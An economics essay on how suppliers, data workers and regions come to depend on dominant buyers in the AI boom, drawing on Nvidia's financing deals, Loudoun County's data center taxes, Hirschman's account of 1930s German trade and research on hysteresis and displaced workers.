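Several of a supplier's customers can also depend on the same AI company. Suppose Nvidia sold a tenth of its chips to each of three cloud providers, and each provider used half of them to serve the same AI company. That company would then account for 15% of Nvidia's sales, even though each provider bought only 10%. In practice, OpenAI rents computing capacity from both CoreWeave and Oracle, so their chip orders are less independent than they look.

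Some of the money also comes from Nvidia. By July 2026 it had invested $99 billion in other companies, including firms that buy or use its products, and had promised another $25 billion. It had also committed $36 billion to renting computing capacity from smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. Those companies can take the capacity back if another customer will pay more, so Nvidia is in effect promising them a minimum income, typically for six years.

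In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a data center campus in Ohio. The guarantees could reach $105 billion. They begin as each data center opens, fall as OpenAI makes its payments, and end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. With limited exceptions, the campus may use only Nvidia's computing equipment during the 20-year leases.

Deals like this help Nvidia sell more chips, but they also raise its losses if demand falls. When a customer runs out of money, an ordinary supplier loses that customer's future orders, but Nvidia could also lose the value of its investment and have to pay the rent it guaranteed.

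Nvidia said these arrangements exist because many AI companies and smaller cloud providers can't borrow as cheaply as an established firm. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its revenue was running at roughly $20 billion a year. To meet those commitments, OpenAI needed either very fast growth or a lot of outside funding. Suppliers to such a company therefore depend on its investors and lenders as well as its customers.

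### Memory makers move their factories towards AI

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and passes data to the processor very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Micron has said that making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory.

A memory maker that moves 10% of its capacity to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips makes 10% less ordinary memory and gains only about a third of that amount in high-bandwidth memory. If all three major memory makers do this, ordinary memory becomes scarce and phone and computer makers pay more for it. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply more to larger customers in faster-growing markets.

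While ordinary memory is scarce, these companies have good alternatives to any one AI customer. If one cancelled, Micron could sell to another or make more memory for laptops. But if AI spending fell everywhere, all three companies would turn back to laptops and phones at the same time, and the price of memory would drop. Micron would also have to rebuild the consumer business it closed.

Nvidia has offered its suppliers some protection by committing to future purchases. These commitments, which cover parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. At October's rate of production, $390 billion would cover Nvidia's production costs for more than three years. Nvidia (2026) expects revenue to grow by about 70% in its 2028 fiscal year, so it may use the supplies sooner.

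### Why Nvidia can charge so much

Nvidia has a few enormous customers but doesn't give them low prices. In October 2026 it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, and 67 cents after research and other operating expenses too. In Emerson's terms, its customers depend on it at least as much as it depends on them, because they can't easily get enough comparable chips elsewhere, and a cloud company that waits may lose business to one that doesn't.

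Scarcity also means that Nvidia would lose little if a customer left. The customer that accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue spent about $15.4 billion in the July quarter. If other companies were waiting for chips, Nvidia could sell them that customer's share at about the same price, and its dependence on that customer would be close to zero.

Now suppose there is no queue. Nvidia loses the $15.4 billion of sales but saves the 25% of that sum that the chips would have cost to make, so it is $11.5 billion worse off. If it has already promised to buy the parts and can't use them for anything else, it loses the whole $15.4 billion. The customer's share of sales is 16% in each case.

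The chips were still scarce in the summer of 2026. Nvidia said that supply was limiting its sales, and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts that the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out".

### What could give the buyers more power

Spare computing capacity would quickly weaken suppliers' position. Goldman Sachs has warned that data center occupancy will peak in late 2026 and that owners could then be left with space they can't fill. Cloud companies with empty data centers would have to cut prices and would have little reason to order more chips. Oracle's ability to reassign capacity within hours would be worth much less if every other client already had enough.

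Buyers can also design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do. Nvidia's high margins give them a strong reason to. Suppose a cloud company spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia's chips, which cost Nvidia $5 billion to make. If the cloud company could design equivalent chips for $3 billion a year and have them made for $7 billion, it would save $10 billion. Equivalent chips are hard to design, and software written for Nvidia's may need expensive changes. But even a partly successful effort helps the buyer negotiate, because it no longer needs Nvidia for everything.

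The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that the risk of customers cutting back gives Nvidia good reason to invest in new ones. The smaller cloud companies it supports are less likely than its big customers to have the money to design their own chips and stop buying Nvidia's. But they are also less likely to survive a slump, so Nvidia may be taking on a greater risk that its customers fail.

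Orders can stop even while people want more AI. Nvidia says in its filing that customers may postpone purchases because they lack land, electricity, buildings or capital. A cloud company can't use new chips if its data center has no power. The delay can hurt a supplier almost as much as a cancellation, especially if the supplier has borrowed to expand.

Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter after October. The drop is small and doesn't show that customers have gained bargaining power, since it could also come from more expensive parts or from new products, which often cost more to make at first. A drop caused by customers demanding lower prices would be better evidence.

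### Which contracts protect suppliers

A cloud company takes the least risk when the customer pays for the equipment. Some of Oracle's large AI customers pay in advance for chips or bring their own, according to Aesop Academy. If one of them leaves, Oracle may still have an empty building and an electricity contract, but it doesn't have to repay a loan for the chips.

CoreWeave relies heavily on take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. These contracts work well if a customer changes its mind, but offer little protection if the customer runs out of money, because CoreWeave would have to seek payment alongside the other creditors. A guarantee from a richer company protects better against that risk, which is why Nvidia's support matters to the developer of OpenAI's Ohio campus.

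CoreWeave's backlog is also conditional on the company providing the promised service on time. In late 2025 an outside developer fell behind on a data center, and CoreWeave had to rearrange customers' contracts. The $104 billion backlog is therefore a good sign of demand, but the income is not fully guaranteed.

### Data workers

AI companies depend on people to label images, rate answers and write examples for models to learn from, and usually hire them through firms such as Appen, Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. A worker may earn most of their income from one AI company's project without having a contract with that company or even knowing its name.

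On 22 January 2024, Appen told the Australian stock exchange that Google was ending its contract. Google had provided $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million revenue in 2023, or 30%. The work would stop by 19 March, eight weeks later, and Appen said it had received no earlier warning. A union of Google workers estimated that at least 2,000 people would be affected.

Appen's gross margin on the Google work was 26%, so losing it cost the company about $21.5 million a year in gross profit. Appen had been spending the other $61 million of annual revenue from Google on doing the work, probably mostly on pay. The workers as a group therefore lost more than Appen, unless many of them quickly found similar work.

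Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. The news site Rest of World reported that workers learned of this by email and lost access almost immediately. The platform left several other countries around the same time. Someone who has spent a year learning its rules and building a good rating can't use either on another platform.

Scale AI lost customers after Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion in June 2025 and hired its chief executive. Google and other AI companies had reason to worry that Meta might learn what they were working on, and Google planned to take its work elsewhere. Reuters reported that Google had paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue. In July, Scale laid off 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors.

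The Fisher brothers would have recognised this risk, since a supplier that gets too close to one customer may frighten off the rest. The total amount of data work didn't necessarily fall, because competitors such as Surge and Mercor could take over what Scale lost, but Scale's contractors would benefit only if a competitor hired them.

Some data workers are well paid. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists, said in October 2025 that its more than 30,000 contractors earned over $85 an hour on average. A doctor can refuse a low offer and see patients instead, but people doing more general work have less choice. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project for Meta with about 5,000 workers and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21, according to press reports.

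A 24% pay cut that thousands of people may accept looks like monopsony power, and the Mechanical Turk experiments suggest that online workers often put up with low pay even when they can switch easily. But AI models may also need less help with simple tasks as they improve, which would lower pay for those tasks even in a competitive market. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much the work was worth to Meta, which only Meta is likely to know.

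Most of these workers are officially independent contractors, so they usually have no right to notice or redundancy pay. A lawsuit filed in California in May 2025 accused Surge of misclassifying workers as contractors and not paying them for training. If such cases succeed, closing a project overnight will become more expensive, but an AI company could still end its contract with Surge and leave Surge to cover the cost.

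### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks the agents can't do themselves, such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent can search the profiles, send instructions and arrange payment.

The site soon claimed hundreds of thousands of sign-ups, but creating a profile is free, so sign-ups are a poor measure of how much work there is. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work there and earned nothing. Most of the tasks Rogers was offered were publicity for AI companies. An agent may have sent the messages, but people at those companies had decided what to promote.

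So far, activity on RentAHuman looks more like people advertising through software than like AI systems with needs of their own. Hardly anyone can depend on it for a living if there are far more workers than paid tasks. A worker who did get regular jobs there would be in a weak position, because so many others would be ready to replace them.

It is also unclear who the employer would be. An AI agent can't be one, since it has no legal standing to sign a contract or pay damages. The person who gave the agent its budget is the most obvious candidate, but they may not have known the agent would hire anybody. The company that runs the agent may have had no part in the task, and RentAHuman can say it only introduced the two sides. A court might also decide that the worker was self-employed and had no employer.

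Suppose an AI agent sends someone to inspect a roof and the person falls. An employer would often be responsible for an employee's safety, but this worker might have to find out who owned the agent before making a claim. The EU's Platform Work Directive could help if a site controls how people work, but it may not cover a site that only carries advertisements.

### Is any buyer both single and dominant?

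AI chips have more than one important buyer. Several rich companies compete for Nvidia's chips, and the largest direct customer provides about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue, down from nearly a quarter a year earlier.

OpenAI comes much closer to being a single dominant buyer for Oracle's future data centers. It is also the only planned tenant of the Ohio campus, where the owner will have 20-year leases and a guarantee. In data work, a project often has just one buyer. Appen always had customers besides Google, but a worker whose whole income came from rating Google's search results effectively depended on Google alone.

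AI companies as a group are a dominant buyer of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's most expensive chips. Unlike a single buyer, they bid against each other and push prices up. But if investors lost confidence in AI, the companies could all cut their orders in the same month, which would hurt suppliers about as much as losing a single customer of the same size.

Nvidia may pose a greater risk to memory makers than any AI company does. It combines the demand of hundreds of AI companies and cloud providers into one set of orders, and it can decide which memory maker gets them. Nvidia has to make large commitments to secure its supply while memory is scarce. If memory became plentiful, its suppliers would have less bargaining power, and they would already have rebuilt their factories to serve it.

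## How regions come to depend on one buyer, and what influence it gains

A buyer can demand lower prices from a supplier that depends on it. If a whole region depends on it, the buyer may also gain influence over taxes, planning decisions and even foreign policy, because the region's government has to consider what would happen if the spending stopped. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how this works between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany as his main example.

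### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman thought foreign trade could make a country more powerful in two ways. It could bring in goods the country needed for war, which he called the supply effect. It could also give the country's trading partners something to lose, so the country could get its way by threatening to stop trading. He called this the influence effect.

Stopping trade hurts both sides, so threatening to stop it works only if the other side would be hurt much more. Suppose a small country exports $200 million of goods a year, half of them to a large neighbour that imports $5 billion a year. If the trade stops, the small country has to find new buyers for half its exports, while the large one has to replace only 2% of its imports.

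The small country's dependence also grows with the time and trouble it would take to adjust, and with the strength of the groups that earn their living from the trade. Farmers who sell wheat to the large country will press their government to stay on good terms with it, so the large country may get what it wants without threatening anyone.

A country that wanted influence would therefore trade in ways that look wasteful. It would choose small, poor partners over rich ones, pay them more than the market price, and buy goods they couldn't sell elsewhere.

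### Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe

In 1934 and 1935, Hjalmar Schacht, the head of Germany's central bank, set up a system of trade treaties with the countries of south-eastern Europe. Germany was short of foreign currency, so it paid for their grain and livestock by crediting them with marks that they could spend only on German goods. A country with a large balance of marks had good reason to keep buying German machinery, and then needed German spare parts.

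These countries had few better offers. According to Gross's *Imperial Institutions* (2010), 70 to 80% of the region's people lived off farming, and the prices of their main exports had been falling almost continually since 1925. After annexing Austria in March 1938, Germany accounted for between a third and a half of the region's exports and imports. Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia together supplied only 13.2% of Germany's imports in 1939, or about 3% each on average.

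Some industries had almost no customers other than Germany. In 1938, Yugoslavia sent Germany 99% of the bauxite it mined. But Germany needed bauxite to make aluminium for aircraft and got more than 60% of its bauxite imports from the region, so in this case each side could have hurt the other.

Gross argues that Germany's trade secured the neutrality of Yugoslavia and Romania. In 1937 Yugoslavia's prime minister, Milan Stojadinović, vetoed any limits on trade with Germany because the economy relied too much on that trade, and then resisted French attempts to draw the country into a closer alliance. Romania held out longer because it had oil, which it could sell anywhere. In 1938 it too moved towards Germany, and the following spring the two countries agreed to develop Romania's farms, forests and oil together. One Romanian minister told a German diplomat that the policy came from love of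 Romania, not of Germany.

### How much influence did the trade buy?

Romania's change of course is weak evidence for Hirschman's theory because it came when Germany was also becoming more dangerous. The annexation of Austria brought the German army to the borders of Hungary and Yugoslavia, and convinced many British and French leaders that Germany would dominate the region. A Romanian government that sold nothing to Germany might still have avoided provoking it. Stojadinović's veto is better evidence because it came before the annexation, but he also admired fascist government and may have favoured Germany anyway.

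The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone did little to help Germany exploit its smaller trading partners. Exploitation generally began with military occupation, and was then massive. Ritschl also attributed part of the region's earlier dependence on Germany to the collapse of its trade with the Soviet Union, and found that the adjusted pattern of trade resembled that of 1913. If so, Schacht's treaties may have created less of the dependence than Hirschman thought. In 1925, eight years before Hitler took power, Germany already traded more with small countries than Britain or France did, by Hirschman's own measure.

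Ritschl's findings count against the claim that Germany got goods cheaply, but less against the claim that it gained influence. A country that pays its partners well gives them more to lose if trade stops, so the absence of exploitation before the war is roughly what Hirschman's theory predicts.

A stronger objection is that the influence didn't last. In March 1941, Yugoslavia's government joined Germany's alliance. Two days later army officers overthrew it, and Germany invaded within two weeks. Trade had given Yugoslav leaders a reason to avoid a quarrel with Germany, but it hadn't made the country accept German control.

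### Loudoun County's data centers

Loudoun County, Virginia, near Washington, D.C., has more than 250 data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*). They provide almost 40% of the county's tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?* (2026). Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) puts their share of local taxes at 45%, perhaps because it counts different taxes or a different year. The data centers' taxes come to about $1.3 billion this year, according to Sowers's *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (2026).

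The county relies on growth in this revenue as well as its current level. Loudoun Coalition says data center taxes are rising by 14% and account for 69% of the increase in local taxes. These figures imply that total local taxes will grow by almost 9%, but would grow by less than 3% if data center taxes stayed flat.

The county has used the money for new schools and roads, and has cut its property tax rate by about 30% over the past decade. The rate is now $0.805 per $100 of assessed value, which implies it was about $1.15 before the cut. The owner of a house assessed at $700,000 pays $5,635 a year instead of about $8,050. Most residents' bills don't fall, because their houses keep rising in value. Blue Ridge Leader reports that the average homeowner's bill was due to go up by about $141 even though the rate stayed the same.

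Loudoun resembles Hirschman's small country in some ways. A technology company loses little by building its next data center somewhere else, and other places are competing for the business. Neighbouring Prince William County expects $549.7 million from data centers in its 2027 fiscal year, about 28% of its general fund tax revenue, according to Potomac Local (2026). Metro Atlanta has overtaken northern Virginia in data center construction this year.

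But a company can't move a data center once it's built, so the county and the state can also take advantage of the company (hold-up by a government). Taylor (2026) reports in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* that Virginia this year approved the first statewide tax in the United States on data centers' electricity use. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock, or 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, would owe about $9.6 million a year.

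Tony Howard, the president of the Loudoun Chamber of Commerce, objected in *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry* that the new tax sends "a troubling message" to data centers and other employers. Hirschman would have expected this, since businesses that benefit from a large buyer's spending have their own reasons to defend that buyer. The local business lobby failed to stop the new tax, but Virginia kept a much larger sales tax exemption for data centers.

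### Why ageing equipment matters

Loudoun taxes computer equipment in data centers at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, more than five times the rate on buildings and land. Servers lose value quickly, so each one brings in less tax every year.

Suppose companies install $100 million of servers in a county each year, and the assessed value of each batch falls each year by a fifth of its original price. A new batch brings in $4.15 million in tax in its first year and $0.83 million in its fifth. With five batches of different ages, the county collects $12.45 million a year. The table shows what happens if companies then stop buying servers.

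| Years since the last purchase | Tax revenue | Share of the original revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.45 million | 100% |
| 1 | $8.30 million | 67% |
| 2 | $4.98 million | 40% |
| 3 | $2.49 million | 20% |
| 4 | $0.83 million | 7% |

In this example, Loudoun County loses a third of its equipment tax in one year even though every data center stays open. In practice, it would still collect tax on the buildings and the land under them. But the county's revenue depends on how much companies have recently spent on servers, as well as on whether they stay.

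Marketplace explains that Loudoun County has needed to keep approving new data centers to make up for old ones as they age. Companies can also replace the servers in existing buildings, but the county has no control over when they do. In one recent year the county collected less than it expected because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than planned, mainly because of electricity grid problems.

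### The stabilisation fund

Loudoun's budget managers overestimated data center revenue one year and underestimated it the next, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. They proposed putting more than $70 million into a fund to cover unexpected shortfalls, and the county created the fund in 2023. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* lists a further contribution of $47.7 million. That would fully fund the reserve under the county's guidelines, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025).

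Robert Wertz, who assesses taxes for the county, told Marketplace that most of the money in the fund will come from data center taxes. This makes sense because the county saves part of an uncertain income while it lasts and keeps the savings if the data centers leave. Saving the money also makes the county slightly less dependent on the data centers, because it hasn't committed that money to ongoing expenses such as teachers' salaries.

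The fund's main weakness is its size. Seventy million dollars is about 5% of this year's data center revenue, or less than three weeks' worth. It could cover a small forecasting error, which is what Wertz says it is for. If revenue fell by a third, as in the first year of the example above, the county would be short by more than $400 million, and data center taxes would be too low to refill the fund.

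After that, the county would have to raise other taxes or cut spending. Wertz thinks Loudoun has the lowest tax rate in the Washington area, which gives it some room to raise rates. But voters are used to low rates, and some of the spending is hard to undo. The county's latest six-year plan for roads, schools and other construction is $475 million larger than the previous one, and a new school still needs teachers and maintenance after the tax revenue that paid for the building has fallen.

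### Taxes without many jobs

People in a company town depended on the company for their wages, and often for their homes, whereas data centers support Loudoun County mainly through taxes. For its 2026 fiscal year the county expected jobs to grow by about 2%, while the value of taxable real estate had risen by 20% during 2024. Not all of that increase came from data centers, but the taxable value of commercial and industrial property has grown much faster than that of housing, rising by 31% in 2026 compared with 2%.

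Many residents who don't work for technology companies still depend on data centers for their jobs. Loudoun's proposed 2026 budget added 240 county positions, many to staff new public facilities. If data center revenue collapsed, a librarian could lose their job.

A company that a region depends on for taxes has a different kind of influence from one it depends on for jobs. Pullman's tenants were afraid that if they moved out, the company would give their work to someone else. A data center company can't punish an individual taxpayer for opposing it, because it can't withdraw one household's share of the benefit. Its influence is therefore likely to be strongest over the officials who have to balance the budget.

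Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to keep more data centers out. For the $700,000 house in the earlier example, $1,500 is about three-fifths of the savings from the lower tax rate. Other residents have complained about how much power and water data centers use. The county has begun to restrict data center construction despite the revenue it brings.

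That fits Hirschman's theory better than it may seem, because a dependent government should be reluctant to do anything that would close its existing data centers, but limiting new ones is less risky. Still, the county's revenue will be more exposed if that revenue turns out to depend on new buildings every year.

### Places that gave tax breaks

Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax. The exemption was expected to cost about $1.54 million a year, but it cost roughly $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. The committee wants to end the exemption, although its county benefits more than most from the data centers the exemption attracts.

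Opponents told Sowers that Virginia's exemptions cost much more than the property taxes data centers generate, which is doubtful for the state as a whole. Loudoun and Prince William alone expect about $1.85 billion from those taxes, more than the $1.6 billion figure for the exemption's cost, though that cost may have grown since 2025. A better objection is that residents of the whole state share the loss of sales tax, while the counties with data centers collect the property tax.

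Sales tax exemptions for data centers will cost Georgia's school districts roughly $300 million this year, according to a Good Jobs First estimate reported in *Georgia's building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026). Good Jobs First tracks public subsidies and often criticizes them. By its estimates, Gwinnett County's schools will lose the most, $35.5 million, and Newton County's the least, $3.6 million. A spokesperson for Cobb County's schools, which stand to lose about $18 million, said they hadn't seen any impact from data centers.

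Research from the University of Georgia found that about 70% of the data center construction would have happened without the exemptions. If the same share applies to the $300 million in lost school tax, schools would have received about $210 million of it without the exemptions. They would not have received the other $90 million, because those data centers wouldn't have come. The data centers that the exemptions did attract also pay property taxes, so the net cost to schools is probably lower than $210 million.

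A state that offers such an exemption gets less from the buyer but may depend on it almost as much. Georgia's schools don't depend on the sales tax that the state exempts, but its counties still collect property tax from data centers and can come to rely on it, as Loudoun has. The exemptions persist partly because each state fears that companies will build elsewhere if it ends them. Suppliers face the same problem when they accept a bad contract to keep it from a competitor.

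### Gifts and consent

Data center companies have also given money directly to the places where they want to build. Lozano Carver (2026), in *To win over locals, data centers pump $340M into rural Texas projects*, counted more than $343 million in donations and investments across Texas. They include $38 million for water infrastructure in Temple, $3 million for a water tower in the town of Turkey and $10,000 for a barbecue for emergency workers in Medina County. Much of the money went to communities that had fought data centers. The true total is probably higher because companies don't announce every donation.

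*Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes similar gifts in other states. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in Saline, Michigan, near a $43 billion data center. The gift equals about two cents for every $100 the project costs. In Pennsylvania, a developer offered $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township if it could build a data center for Amazon. Some residents called the offer a bribe.

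A one-off gift creates much less dependence than an annual tax payment. Turkey will still have its water tower if the company leaves, so the company can't later threaten to take it away. Gifts are more useful for winning consent before construction starts. The German business groups that promoted trade with south-eastern Europe also tried to use trade fairs, films and student exchanges to make dependence more attractive.

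The gifts are large for the towns but may be small compared with what residents think they are losing. Neuhaus-Palmer said she would pay $1,500 a year to avoid living near data centers. Over seven years that comes to $10,500, so a single payment of $10,000 would not be enough for someone who felt the same way and planned to stay that long. People who mind the data centers less, or who need the money more, might be glad to accept the payment.

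Offers like these haven't ended the opposition. According to *Data center backlash heats up* (Sowers, 2026), by September 2026 the opposition was influencing candidates' positions in the US midterm elections and had prompted legislation in Loudoun. In Florida, the developers of Project Tango offered to hide their building behind a small forest, but the project still failed, Hoplamazian reports.

It is hard to tell from these cases how often gifts change people's minds. Companies probably give most where opposition is strongest, so towns that receive money could be more hostile than others even if the gifts work. A better test would compare towns that had received money with similar ones that hadn't, and places that already rely on data center taxes with places that don't.

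### When a whole country sells AI hardware

Taiwan and South Korea depend on AI spending through exports. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, are two of the three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan's TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins AI chips to their memory. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that one company does close to 90% of this work.

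Akimitsu compares the two sides of such markets using an index that Hirschman introduced in 1945. The index is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large companies that would produce the same score.

| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
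|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of advanced AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 |

The sellers of hardware are much more concentrated than the cloud companies and AI developers that need it. This is almost the reverse of Germany's position in the 1930s, when one large country bought from several small ones. If Taiwan stopped packaging chips, its customers couldn't get most of them packaged elsewhere. Akimitsu adds that inputs like these are a small part of the cost of the final product, so buyers have more to fear from losing them than from a price rise.

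For that reason, no single AI company is likely to have much influence over Taiwan while chips are scarce. The US government may have more, because it can combine trade policy with military support, but that influence doesn't come only from buying chips.

Taiwan and South Korea could still lose heavily if AI spending fell. The influence Hirschman described requires someone who can threaten to stop buying and agree to continue in return for a concession. When hundreds of companies cut their orders because investors have lost confidence, a government has nobody to make a concession to. A country can therefore have a strong bargaining position and still be very exposed to a slump.

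AI hardware's share of exports can exaggerate this exposure, because some of the hardware's value comes from imported parts. For example, a country might have a national income of $800 billion and exports of $500 billion, of which $150 billion is AI hardware. If imported parts make up 40% of the hardware's value, the country adds $90 billion. AI hardware then provides 30% of exports but about 11% of national income.

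Even so, the AI hardware industry can account for most of the country's growth. If AI hardware grows by 40% and everything else by 1%, the economy grows by 5.4%, and AI hardware contributes 4.5 percentage points of that. Someone who looked only at the total would think the economy was doing very well, although most people would work in industries that were barely growing. If AI hardware instead shrank by 40% while everything else still grew by 1%, national income would fall by 3.6%, before counting the losses to shops and other businesses that serve its workers.

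A chip boom can also make a country more dependent by weakening its other industries. Foreign buyers need the country's currency to pay for chips, so the currency tends to rise in value. If it rises by 10%, a machine-tool maker has to charge foreign customers $110,000 for a machine that sold for $100,000 to earn the same amount in local currency. Chip companies may also hire away the toolmaker's engineers and compete with it for electricity.

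Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble Dutch manufacturers had when the Netherlands began exporting natural gas. A central bank can slow the rise in the currency by buying foreign assets, and a government can save part of the extra tax revenue, much as Loudoun does. But if the toolmaker closes, the country loses one of the industries it would turn to when chip orders fall.

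## What happens when a dominant buyer leaves

When a dominant buyer leaves, or pays much less than it used to, many of its suppliers don't go back to what they did before, because switching back costs money, just as switching to the buyer did, and the old trade may have shrunk in the meantime. Economists use the term hysteresis when a change persists like this after its cause has gone.

### Why suppliers stay when the terms get worse

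Suppose a firm earns 100 a year in its old trade and could earn 130 by serving a new buyer. Switching would cost 150. Switching back would cost 400, because the firm would have to replace machines it had sold and win back customers who had found other suppliers. At a discount rate of 10%, an extra 30 a year forever is worth 300 today (30/0.1). That is twice the cost of switching, so the firm switches.

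Now suppose the buyer starts to cut what it pays. Going back costs 400, which is worthwhile only if it raises the firm's income by 40 a year, so the firm stays until the buyer pays less than 60 a year. But it wouldn't have switched in the first place for less than 115. Between 60 and 115, a firm's choice depends on whether it has already switched. At 90, for example, a firm that has switched keeps serving the buyer, while an otherwise identical firm that hasn't stays in the old trade.

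The buyer can therefore attract the firm with 130 and later pay it 61, which is 39% less than the firm earned before switching. If the original terms had lasted, switching would have made the firm better off by 150. But once it had switched, it would lose 700 if the buyer stopped buying, because it would exchange income worth 1,300 for income worth 1,000 and pay 400 to switch back.

These figures assume that the old trade still pays 100. If it now pays only 70, the firm won't go back until the buyer's terms fall below 30. If the old trade pays less than 40, going back isn't worth the 400 it costs, even after the buyer has gone, so the firm closes.

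### Why uncertainty makes firms slower to move

*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) notes that firms wait to invest until prices are well above their costs, and stay in business through long periods of losses. The standard theory of investment explains neither behavior. Dixit compared these decisions to financial options. A firm that acts now when it could wait gives up the chance to learn first that acting might be a mistake.

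Suppose the buyer's terms have fallen to 55. If they were certain to stay there, going back would be worth 450 and cost 400, so the firm would leave. But suppose the terms will change once more in a year, rising or falling by 30 with equal odds, and then stay fixed. If the firm waits and the terms rise to 85, it stays and avoids spending 400 to gain 150. If they fall to 25, it goes back and gains 350 after the cost. A half chance of gaining 350 in a year is worth about 159 today, while leaving at once brings a net gain of only 50.

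The same reasoning makes a firm in the old trade slower to switch to the buyer.

| | Switches to the buyer if it pays more than | Goes back if it pays less than |
|---|---|---|
| Terms certain to stay the same | 115 | 60 |
| Terms due to rise or fall by 30 in a year | 140 | 35 |

The gap between the two switching points almost doubles, from 55 to 105. Larger swings would widen it further, because they make a hasty decision more expensive. An unpredictable buyer must offer more to attract new suppliers, but it can cut what it pays existing suppliers further before they leave.

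Economists have used this idea to explain American imports in the 1980s. A strong dollar made it profitable for foreign firms to enter the American market, and many stayed after the dollar fell because they had already paid for dealers and advertising. But a small supplier that waits may run out of money before conditions improve.

### The value of keeping an option open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had made a similar point about nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose building on a wild valley is worth 120, and leaving it alone will turn out to be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal odds. Leaving it alone is worth 100 on average, so a planner who has to make a permanent choice today should build.

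If the planner will know the valley's value in a year, though, waiting is better. Suppose the delay reduces the value of building to 110. Half the time the planner keeps a valley worth 200, and half the time the planner builds and gets 110, so waiting is worth 155 on average, ignoring interest. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". It gives equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, as an example of a commitment that is hard to reverse.

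Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stressed that Arrow and Fisher's argument was about information that arrives whether or not anyone builds. A supplier may be in a different position, because it often learns how a buyer behaves only by selling to it. In that case, the supplier would learn little by waiting, and a small trial order might be the best way to find out.

A supplier can also keep some of its old machines and customers after it switches. Suppose this cuts the cost of going back from 400 to 100 for the firm in the earlier example. The firm would then leave as soon as the buyer's terms fell below 90. If the buyer would otherwise have cut its terms to 60, keeping the old machines and customers is worth 30 a year to the firm, even if it never goes back.

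### What workers lose with their jobs

In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow workers' earnings from 1974 to 1986. They studied 6,435 people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986. Each firm had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak in the late 1970s, so most of the workers probably lost their jobs rather than quit.

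The researchers compared workers who lost their jobs with workers who kept the same employer throughout. For example, people who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 earned $2,108 less in 1986 than their 1974–79 average, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the pay of workers who kept their jobs rose by $3,095. Losing the job therefore cost about $5,203 a year, more than twice the drop in these workers' own pay.

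Across the whole group, the loss equaled 40% of a worker's 1979 earnings in the first year and 27% in the fifth, and it hardly shrank after the third. Unemployment accounted for at most about a quarter of what workers lost over time, and the rest came from lower earnings in their new jobs. Workers' earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left. People who kept their jobs at the shrinking firms lost about a fifth as much as those who didn't.

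Firms may have laid off their least productive workers, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers checked for this by allowing each worker's earnings to follow a separate trend, and the estimated losses rose slightly. They also left out the roughly one in four workers who never appeared in the state's earnings records again. Some had moved or become self-employed, but others were probably out of work, so the true losses may be larger. However, workers with this much seniority made up only about 18% of those who lost jobs nationally.

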